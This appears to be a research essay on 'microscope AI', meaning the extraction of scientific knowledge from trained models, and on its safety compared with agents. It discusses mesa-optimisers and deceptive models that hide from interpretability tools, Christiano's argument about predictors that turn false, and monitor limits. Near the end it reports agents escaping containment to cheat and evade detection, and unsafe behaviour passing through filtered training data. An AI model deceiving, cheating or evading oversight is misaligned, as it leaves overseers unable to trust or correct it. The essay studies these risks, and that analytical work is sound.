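Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could segregate a city. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After several rounds the board was segregated, which showed how even mild preferences could produce segregation. This how-possibly explanation became a candidate for a how-actually explanation only years later, when researchers looked at real cities and found limited evidence that such preferences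 are one cause of segregation.

In Oh and Jin's view, reliability and faithfulness cannot support the strong reading. Even the weak reading requires more than a description of the model, because such a description does not distinguish features that matter in nature from accidents of the training data. If the description were enough, the left and right markers would count as a possible mechanism of COVID-19. To count as a hypothesis about the phenomenon, the description has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or be open to an experimental test. The last condition is easy to meet because it requires only that a test be possible, and most of the protein features with a biological label would meet it.

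### Evidence that links a model to its subject

Sullivan holds that an opaque model can help people to understand a phenomenon if there is enough scientific evidence connecting the two. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- A network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs has a strong link, because doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
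- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which its developers attributed to routine screening. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order a test.
- A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has hardly any. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it tracked were matters of grooming and of how people pose for such pictures.

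This does not conflict with Oh and Jin's argument, since the linking evidence comes from outside the model. But Sullivan challenges the assumption that scientists need to look very far inside a model. She points out that a climate scientist whose program computes factorials does not need to know which of two standard methods it uses. The comparison is limited because nobody has a definition of what a disease-prediction network computes, as they do for a factorial. If the network has picked up an unknown sign of disease, researchers have to find out what the sign is before they can collect evidence about it.

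Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that the real problem is often "mechanism uncertainty" rather than the link. A model trained on measurements already has an empirical connection to its subject, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the relationships it has found. Jensen compares such models to phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them, as Kepler's ellipses do. Jensen's description seems to fit better than Sullivan's when a network predicts well at many hospitals for unknown reasons. But the link is still a problem when a network has learned to recognise its image sources.

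Oh was more optimistic about explanations two years before the paper with Jin. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) responds to critics who reject explanations produced after training because these only approximate the model. Oh replies that scientists have always learned from simplified models that are false in some respects, as long as they know where the simplifications lie. Oh calls this bounded factivity, meaning truth within stated limits.

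The paper's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. Their best network relied on nerve structures and two kinds of hormone-producing cells, but not on the insulin-producing cells that research has traditionally focused on. Guided by such explanations, they defined quantities that anyone can measure in pancreatic tissue, such as the distance between fat cells and islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells). After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

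The defence works against the critics it was written for, because an approximate explanation can lead researchers to something real, but it does not answer the 2026 argument. The finding about islets rests on the measured distances and would stand even if the explanation that suggested it had been unfaithful. The finding is also still an association, because nobody has shown in this way that nearby fat cells affect the islets.

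### When good predictions are evidence

Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can explain how the process works. According to Oh, the philosopher Juan Durán applies this idea to machine learning. He looks for signs of reliability in an algorithm's technical quality, its use alongside scientific theory and expert judgement, and its acceptance by scientific communities. Oh and Jin agree that this can justify believing a model's predictions, but they deny that it justifies claims about mechanisms, because a record of correct predictions does not show that such claims are reliable.

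A reliabilist could reply by collecting the second kind of record. If laboratories tested a hundred binding sites proposed by protein features and confirmed ninety, biologists would have good reason to believe the next proposal before testing it. That record would still be outside evidence, but it would not have to be about the particular claim, so the argument does not require a separate experiment for every feature. Such records are scarce and not always encouraging. Only 7% of the flagged DNA regions that Lindsey and colleagues reviewed were likely viruses.

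Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, defend a more direct inference from a model's predictive success to what it represents. The standard no miracles argument holds that the best explanation for the predictive success of science is that its theories are approximately true. They argue that a version of this applies to AI systems such as AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. In their view, AlphaFold2's success suggests that it accurately represents important aspects of proteins.

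Whether success is evidence of shared structure depends on how likely a model without that structure would be to succeed. Imagine 100 models, 10 of which work as the phenomenon does, and two possible tests:

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the right structure that pass | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other models that pass | 81 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Share of passing models with the right structure | 10% | 25% |

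The test under familiar conditions provides no evidence about structure, because both kinds of model pass equally often. The test under new conditions raises the share from 10% to 25%, which is evidence but far from proof. The calculation also needs a starting estimate from another source. Oh and Jin's perfect models correspond to the first column, since both pass every test by definition. Their argument shows that predictive success can never settle the question of structure, but does not rule it out as evidence. The orbit transformer shows why such evidence should not be given too much weight. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, but those systems came from the same simulation as its training data.

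It also matters whether the predictions cover interventions. Oh and Jin's perfect model agrees with the phenomenon on every input, but in the colony example the only input is time. If the input also included the removal of cells, models A and B would have to give different answers, and at least one would be wrong. Similarly, a single-cell model that correctly predicted the effects of new knockdowns would provide evidence about which genes affect which. But biologists could get that evidence from its predictions without examining its internals, which might still resemble a table of results more than a cell.

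### Building mechanisms in during training

Posner and colleagues propose a different kind of model to address the gap. They illustrate the problem with a flagpole. Given the sun's angle, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both calculations predict correctly, but only the first explains its result, because the pole causes the shadow. Training a model only to predict does not favour either calculation.

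Their alternative is the mechanistic world model. A world model is a network that predicts how a system will change over time. A mechanistic one would have three parts:

- variables that describe the system, each with a role such as mass or position
- a library of mechanisms, each of which computes some roles from others
- bindings, which specify the variables that fill each role in a particular system.

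A gravity mechanism, for example, might take two masses and a distance and return a force. The model could use it for the Sun and the Earth and again for the Earth and the Moon, changing only the bindings. People would not supply the roles or the mechanisms. The model would learn them by minimising

complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for poor reuse across systems + prediction errors

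A model with a separate rule for each planet might predict as well as one with a single rule for all of them, but the first two terms would favour the single rule. Posner and colleagues also want such models to propose hypotheses and choose the experiments that would best distinguish between them.

Nobody has built a complete mechanistic world model. Posner and colleagues list systems that achieve parts of one, such as COMET, which learns a library of modules and recombines them in new environments but handles only interactions between two objects at a time. They leave open whether ordinary models would develop explanatory structure if they were large enough.

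The orbits case gives the strongest support, because a network with a separate part for the force yielded Newton's law and a general-purpose transformer did not. Modular addition also gives some support, because those networks developed their circular algorithm only when training penalized large weights. That penalty is a crude form of the preference for simplicity that Posner and colleagues recommend.

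But that pressure is a routine part of training, and nobody added it to make the network explainable. Liu and colleagues got a transformer to learn the gravitational force mainly by shortening its memory, without giving it any mechanisms. In single-cell models, the training data may be a larger obstacle than the design, and a preference for simple mechanisms could lead the model to a simple but wrong one. The cases support the view that training has to give a model some reason to learn a mechanism, but they don't show that this requires an explicit library of mechanisms.

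Oh and Jin also object to building structure into a model because a constraint is itself a claim about the phenomenon, so finding that structure later in an explanation of the model is not a discovery. This applies to Newton's second and third laws in the network of Lemos and colleagues, who built them in, but not to the inverse-square law or the masses, which the network had to learn. So constraints can help a model find structure that nobody supplied.

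They still cannot guarantee it, because a network can compute each step in its own way below the level that a constraint fixes. Posner and colleagues themselves note that many different equations can fit the same data, and that without suitable assumptions there are infinitely many equally good ways to represent the same observations. A mechanistic world model would also produce hypotheses, though these would probably be easier to test because researchers could change one mechanism at a time and compare the predicted effect with an experiment.

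### The outside checks compared

Oh and Jin leave open what good outside evidence consists of. The cases used five kinds:

| Check | Where researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known law or theorem | Modular addition and orbits | Networks had learned known mathematics, and in one design Newton's law |
| Expert database | Proteins and DNA | Many features matched known biology, and a few exposed missing labels |
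| Experiment | Gene regulation and protein stability | Single-cell models mostly failed, while selected protein features predicted stability |
| New group of patients | Retinas, CT scans and Alzheimer's disease | Many associations held, some of them only in small groups |
| Human learners | Chess and retinas | Grandmasters and ophthalmologists improved |

Testing a method on a known law is the best way to find out whether it works, because researchers can tell exactly where it went wrong. But the test can't confirm anything new, because the law is already known. Comparing findings with a database has the same limitation, except where the database is incomplete. A finding that fills a gap may be new, but it needs another kind of check, and the new binding sites that Simon and Zou proposed have not had one.

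Only experiments can directly distinguish causes from correlations, and few of the studies used them. The knockdown experiments were evidence against the idea that attention weights show gene regulation, and the stability measurements supported a large group of protein features but no single mechanism. Testing on a new group of patients is a weaker check on causes, but it is the right check for claims about prediction, and Holland and colleagues mostly make claims of that kind.

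Success with human learners shows that people can learn a concept, not that the concept is true. In chess, both the concepts and the correct answers used to test the players came from AlphaZero. When ophthalmologists learned to tell men's retinas from women's, their answers were checked against the patients' actual sex. The retina result is therefore much stronger evidence about the world.

The retina is also the only one of these cases with a claim that was clearly new to specialists and that independent groups have confirmed, namely that a photograph of the retina reveals a person's sex. But the discovery came from the networks' predictions, and studying how networks make them has mainly helped show where male and female retinas differ.

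Several other claims are new but lack this kind of confirmation. The link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease comes from the closest thing to a complete use of microscope AI, but the outside test was very small. Holland and colleagues tested their associations on much larger groups, but no other team has repeated the analysis. The new formula for dark matter came from a simulation, so it needs to be compared with astronomical observations.

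Even the retinal finding is incomplete in the way Jensen describes. Researchers have good evidence that men's and women's retinas differ, but they do not yet know why.

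## Whether studying models avoids the dangers of agents

Olah proposed microscope AI as a way to benefit from advanced AI without building agents. An agent can do harm because its outputs change the world and because training has usually rewarded it for those changes. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter them. A model trained only to predict a fixed data set gets no such reward, because its predictions do not alter the data. After training, researchers examine the model's internals instead of following its advice, and no AI agent acts on its outputs.

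A model that is only studied can still affect the world, because people act on what they find in its internals. To exploit this, the model would have to represent the people who will study it and shape its own activations to influence them. Language models learn a lot about people, but training them to predict text does not reward them for misleading interpretability researchers. Training a model to look right in the researchers' tools could create that reward. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes a warning by Olah and his co-authors that such training might lead the model to fool them.

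Hubinger judged microscope AI and ten other proposals by four tests:

- Outer alignment: would people want a model that fully achieved its training objective?
- Inner alignment: does training produce a model that pursues this objective and not some other one?
- Training competitiveness: could a leading developer afford the method without losing its lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the result do the work for which people want advanced AI?

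### The limit of perfect prediction

A predictor fully achieves its objective when its error is as small as possible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that this could be harmful. His argument concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. The weight given to a program's prediction halves with each additional bit of the program's length. If only two programs fit the data, one 100 bits long and the other 102, the shorter one gets four times the weight of the longer one, or 80% of the total.

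Some short programs simulate whole worlds, and intelligent beings might develop in them. If these beings realised that somebody was using their world to make predictions, they could predict correctly for a long time and then give a false prediction when it suited them. Nobody could detect this from the data beforehand, because all their earlier predictions would have been right.

Hubinger concludes that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, but he does not treat this as a reason to reject it. No computer can run the universal prior, and methods that finish in a reasonable time could be harmless. Transparency tools might also catch the problem. The argument is still a reason not to assume that a more accurate predictor is always safer to study.

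### Why a predictor may contain a search

For inner alignment, microscope AI requires that the model contain no internal search, whereas other proposals try to ensure that any such search serves the right objective. Requiring no search rules out a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective, provided that people can tell prediction and search apart.

Suppose a model is trained to predict which of three roads ambulance drivers will take to a hospital, and the drivers always take the fastest. To predict their choice on a day with unusual traffic, the model has to estimate the travel times, say 12, 9 and 15 minutes, and pick the smallest. Memorising the usual choice would fail on a day unlike any in the data. So the model has to compute the best action, although training rewarded it only for correct predictions. The same is true of any model that predicts what capable people, companies or chess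 players will do. Hubinger thinks a world model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take" very likely runs some kind of optimisation.

The ambulance model searches for a route that suits the goals of the driver it is predicting. If its input described a driver who wanted the quietest road, its prediction should change. A mesa-optimiser would use a search to select its own outputs, regardless of what the people in its data wanted. This difference matters for safety, but the two kinds of search may be hard to tell apart with interpretability tools. Researchers could exclude questions about which actions are best, but they would then lose much of economics, medicine and psychology. To keep those questions, they would need either a way to estimate the answers without a search or evidence that the search is safe.

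*Tools want to become agents* describes a further risk of asking for the best plan. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all available resources, including the AI itself. A tool that answers well may therefore recommend turning itself into an agent.

The networks in the earlier cases perform little search, if any. AlphaZero's network recognises a checkmate one move ahead, and Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares candidate rhymes before it writes a line. Neither result suggests an objective that extends beyond the game or the poem.

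Detection is a problem even if the distinction is clear in theory. Suppose that 10 of 100 trained models contain a dangerous search and that a tool detects 8 of them. After researchers discard those 8, only 2 of the remaining 92 are dangerous, which is a large improvement. But both contain a kind of search that the tool misses, so checking again with the same tool will not help. A deceptive model may also contain nothing to detect when researchers check it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no reason to plan for finding itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not contain a plan for one.

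### What extraction costs

In 2020, Hubinger expected that developers could train powerful predictors competitively, citing GPT-2. He was less sure how much effort it would take to extract what the predictors had learned. Trained predictors now exist for every subject in the earlier cases, so most of the remaining work is in interpreting them and testing the results. Language models can label thousands of features with little effort, but they haven't reduced the laboratory work needed to find out whether an enzyme binds a sugar where a feature suggests.

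Segerie doubts that extracting knowledge from models is worth attempting. In 2023 he wrote that interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. He pointed out that Go players learn from the behaviour of Go programs, not from their weights. His main example was the first AlphaZero study, which looked only for concepts that people already had. The later grandmaster experiment and work on DNA fragments weaken his claim, although the grandmasters also learned by looking at AlphaZero's moves.

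He also makes a more general argument that divides knowledge into three kinds. The first is already on the internet, where a search engine can find it. The second requires experiments or active thinking, and therefore an agent. The third lies deep in the training data, and he suspects that a model able to extract it without exploring would have to surpass the greatest mathematicians and would therefore be dangerous.

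The last step seems wrong for much of science. The networks that recognised a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina did not need exceptional intelligence to find a pattern across more images than any doctor could compare. When knowledge requires experiments, people can do them, as biologists do when they test a prediction about a protein.

### Whether people can replace agents

Performance competitiveness is the hardest test for microscope AI. Hubinger accepts that it is unlikely to provide fine motor control, or to help with large numbers of small decisions, for which hiring people would cost too much. He thinks it has a better chance where a few decisions matter a great deal, such as in running a company or doing AI research. Keeping a person in charge costs little there, and customers may even pay extra for it, for instance because they find a person easier to negotiate with. People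 could also use what they learn from a model to build other systems safely.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools on two counts, one of them economic. Suppose a laboratory needs ten days for each round of research, five for computer analysis and five for people to study the result and decide what to do next. Even instant analysis would only halve the time. As AI gets faster, people account for a larger share of the delay, so the pressure to remove them grows. They may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human choices at first improved the play. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

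Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next data point learns more from each one, just as a clinical trial that can stop early may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help, since it can always refrain from acting and behave like a tool.

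The proof compares what the two can achieve, not the harm they might do. A hospital could reasonably choose a slower method that its doctors understand. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but not to remove the pressure to adopt them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that developers are already giving in to that pressure because their customers want agents. The argument about data is also weaker when people select the experiments, since a laboratory that trains a model, studies it and then decides what to measure next is choosing its data too, though more slowly than an agent would.

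Olah largely agrees with Gwern that agents will be more competitive by default. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes two ways he thought microscopes might still succeed. Transparency tools could become much better, or machine learning researchers could come to value understanding their models more than setting benchmark records. A group of developers with a large lead might also be able to rely on microscopes for some time while it worked out how to make agents safe.

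### When a model is too large to understand

A network with billions of weights contains more than anyone can keep in mind. Olah argued in 2019 that people could still translate one into readable code with enough effort, even if the code was as long as an operating system. He expected models to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because stronger models would have clearer concepts. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

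How serious this is depends on the step of microscope AI. People can learn something from a model by understanding only part of it. Goodfire, for example, reduced its study of a model with 7 billion weights to 11 measurements of DNA fragments. Partial understanding is not enough for the safety check in the first step, because a dangerous search could be in the part that nobody understood.

Computer-checked proofs might help, because a proof can cover a whole network even if nobody understands every weight. Yip and colleagues' error bound for the neurons in a modular addition network is a small step toward this, but nobody has a comparable result for a large model.

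### Faster progress and dangerous knowledge

Insights into how models work can also make them more capable. Segerie reports that understanding induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better network designs. He expects capabilities to benefit more than safety, because developers have clear measures of capability and no comparable measures of safety. He also worries that the most useful results may be too dangerous to publish.

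In a recent example, *Mechanist*, the AI system for interpretability research, investigated why language models confuse facts with other people's beliefs. A model told that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles may give that answer even when asked where the final really is. *Mechanist* reports that separate attention heads handle questions about facts and questions about beliefs, and that strengthening the right one improved accuracy without further training. The net gain was 15.3% in a model with 410 million weights, 8.8% in one with a billion and 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion, so the gain may be small in the largest models.

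Olah accepted that interpretability probably speeds up AI development but thought the benefits outweighed this drawback. In his view, if researchers who understand their models can design better ones than automated trial and error can, interpretability will speed up progress but also lead to models that are better understood; otherwise, it will do neither. This reasoning is less reassuring if developers can use an insight to improve a model without learning how the rest of it works, as they could with the belief heads.

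Misuse is a separate problem that freezing a model's weights does not address. The clearer the extracted knowledge is, the more easily people with harmful aims can use it, and a company that can withdraw access to a model cannot withdraw a formula somebody has written down. Laboratories can restrict what they publish, but new findings then lose outside checks they need. Hubinger raises a related concern that STEM AI, the proposal to train a model only on science and mathematics, might produce powerful technology without helping anyone make AI safer. Microscope AI has the same weakness when people use it only to study proteins or materials, though they can also use it to study AI models.

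### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed another way to obtain knowledge without agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. It does not rely on the likeliest theory alone:

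probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose one theory of how a drug works has an 80% probability and implies a 1% risk of liver damage, while another has a 20% probability and implies a 31% risk. The overall risk of liver damage is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 31% = 7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1%.

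Scientist AI is an oracle because people use its answers, so its safety depends on how developers train it, whereas microscope AI avoids relying on answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it has no reason to make a prediction come true. They want it to help scientists, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and support research on more intelligent AI. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution. They also expect training to favor honest theories over theories with hidden agendas, but Christiano's argument about the universal prior is a reason to doubt this.

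Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned part of the idea into a formal argument. They make two main demands on training:

1. The data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system then treats human goals and opinions as things to explain, not as things to imitate.
2. Training must never select a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. The researchers call this consequence invariance.

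Separate code compares the odds of harm with and without an answer, and withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. For example, if an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%, the odds become about four times as high, and the logarithm is 1.39. With a threshold of 1, the code would withhold the answer.

According to the paper's main theorem, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions. To get past the guardrail and cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. If a disaster required 20 such errors, and each had an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 20 occurring would be one in 10²⁰. A hidden goal would link the errors, so this figure would no longer apply. The argument therefore depends on training not pushing the predictor towards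 such a goal.

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that developers build around it. The paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts but does not give a finished algorithm. *AI and World Models* (2026) had objected that nobody can prove general results about a system made of neural networks, because no tractable theory describes what they compute. The theorem partly avoids this problem by describing the training process instead of the finished network, but someone still has to show that real training meets the theorem's assumptions.

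*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper by Bengio's non-profit LawZero, says that the team has proposed experiments to test them and that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions. The best-known alternative to agents may therefore become part of an agent.

LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, and in September the Canadian and German governments provided 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, so LawZero would still have the difficult task of keeping up with the largest developers. *AI Alignment Strategies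 from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that safety-by-design approaches also tend to differ significantly from the way leading models are usually trained.

### When agents do the research

Hubinger named AI research as a field where human understanding might compete with agents. Agents have since begun doing such research. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research project from first idea to finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at an ICLR workshop in 2025, and *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. In mathematics, R&D World reports that a version of GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. A computer program verified the proof.

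This evidence has limits. A workshop is easier to get into than a main conference, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading agents scored below 20% on tasks that required replicating whole papers. That figure describes earlier models, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

Microscope AI is least competitive where people can check a result without understanding how the agent found it. For example, a verified proof is correct even if a machine wrote every line. In medicine, however, a forecast may be correct at one hospital because it relies on the scanner used there, and people need to know what the forecast depends on before they can design a test. Understanding therefore still has some value even if agents become better at producing results, but agents can increasingly provide that understanding too.

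### Agents that do the reading

*Mechanist* divides interpretability research among four AI agents. One forms a hypothesis, another designs and runs the experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiments. Another program coordinates the agents, and the system saves findings and open questions between rounds.

In one project, its developers asked it to make the DNA model Evo 2 produce genes for proteins with more helices. *Mechanist* picked a helix feature from an existing sparse autoencoder and strengthened it while Evo 2 wrote the DNA. The averages for 900 sequences were:

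| Steering | Helix content of the predicted proteins |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| A random feature | 43.2% |
| The helix feature | 56.6% |

The random feature is a good control, and the result suggests that Evo 2 uses the helix feature. Stronger steering produced even more helices, but far fewer of the sequences contained a valid gene. All the helix figures are computer predictions, and nobody has made the proteins.

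Evo 2 does not act in this arrangement, but *Mechanist* chooses experiments, writes code and runs it. So far it has acted only on computers, which is much less dangerous than controlling a laboratory or a hospital pump. But Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, writes that agents escaped their containment this year to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. An agent that has to produce convincing findings might cheat similarly. The original argument for microscope AI, that nothing in the arrangement selects its outputs for their effects, therefore no longer applies to the whole arrangement.

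Other AI models do much of the checking. In the developers' comparison of *Mechanist* with two rival systems, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the hypotheses for all three and GPT-5.6 scored them. Human experts scored the systems on a different test, in which the systems received only the main claim of each of 16 published papers and had to test it themselves. The experts gave *Mechanist* between 83% and 92% for its data use, design, execution and analysis. They saw larger differences between the three systems than the AI judges did. The developers attribute this to the experts being better at spotting subtle errors in method, which would mean that AI judges can't fully replace them.

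People can check a random sample of an agent's findings, but small samples leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose an agent labels 1,000 features and experts find no mistakes in 50 of them. If 6% of all the labels were wrong, a clean sample of 50 would still occur about once in 22 tries, so dozens of the remaining labels could easily be wrong. The agent must also be unable to predict which findings will be checked.

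Another risk is that a model's reports about other models could pass on its own unsafe behaviour if developers use them as training data. Nobody has shown that interpretability reports can do this, but *Mechanist* found that answers to safety questions can, even when a filter has judged them safe. It trained a language model to give unsafe advice about laboratory work, had this model answer safety questions, and kept only the answers that passed the filter. It then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers. The copy gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions with images, compared with 20.3% for the original model and 18.3% for a copy trained on answers from a normal model.

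The developers recommend that people work alongside *Mechanist* and set its goals and standards of evidence, but the system would still run the experiments and do most of the evaluation. An activation oracle needs no acting policy, but it can make up answers. A laboratory that wants the speed of agents could confine them to a stored copy of the model, without an internet connection, and have people repeat the most important experiments. The inspecting agent would still have an acting policy, but it could affect very little.
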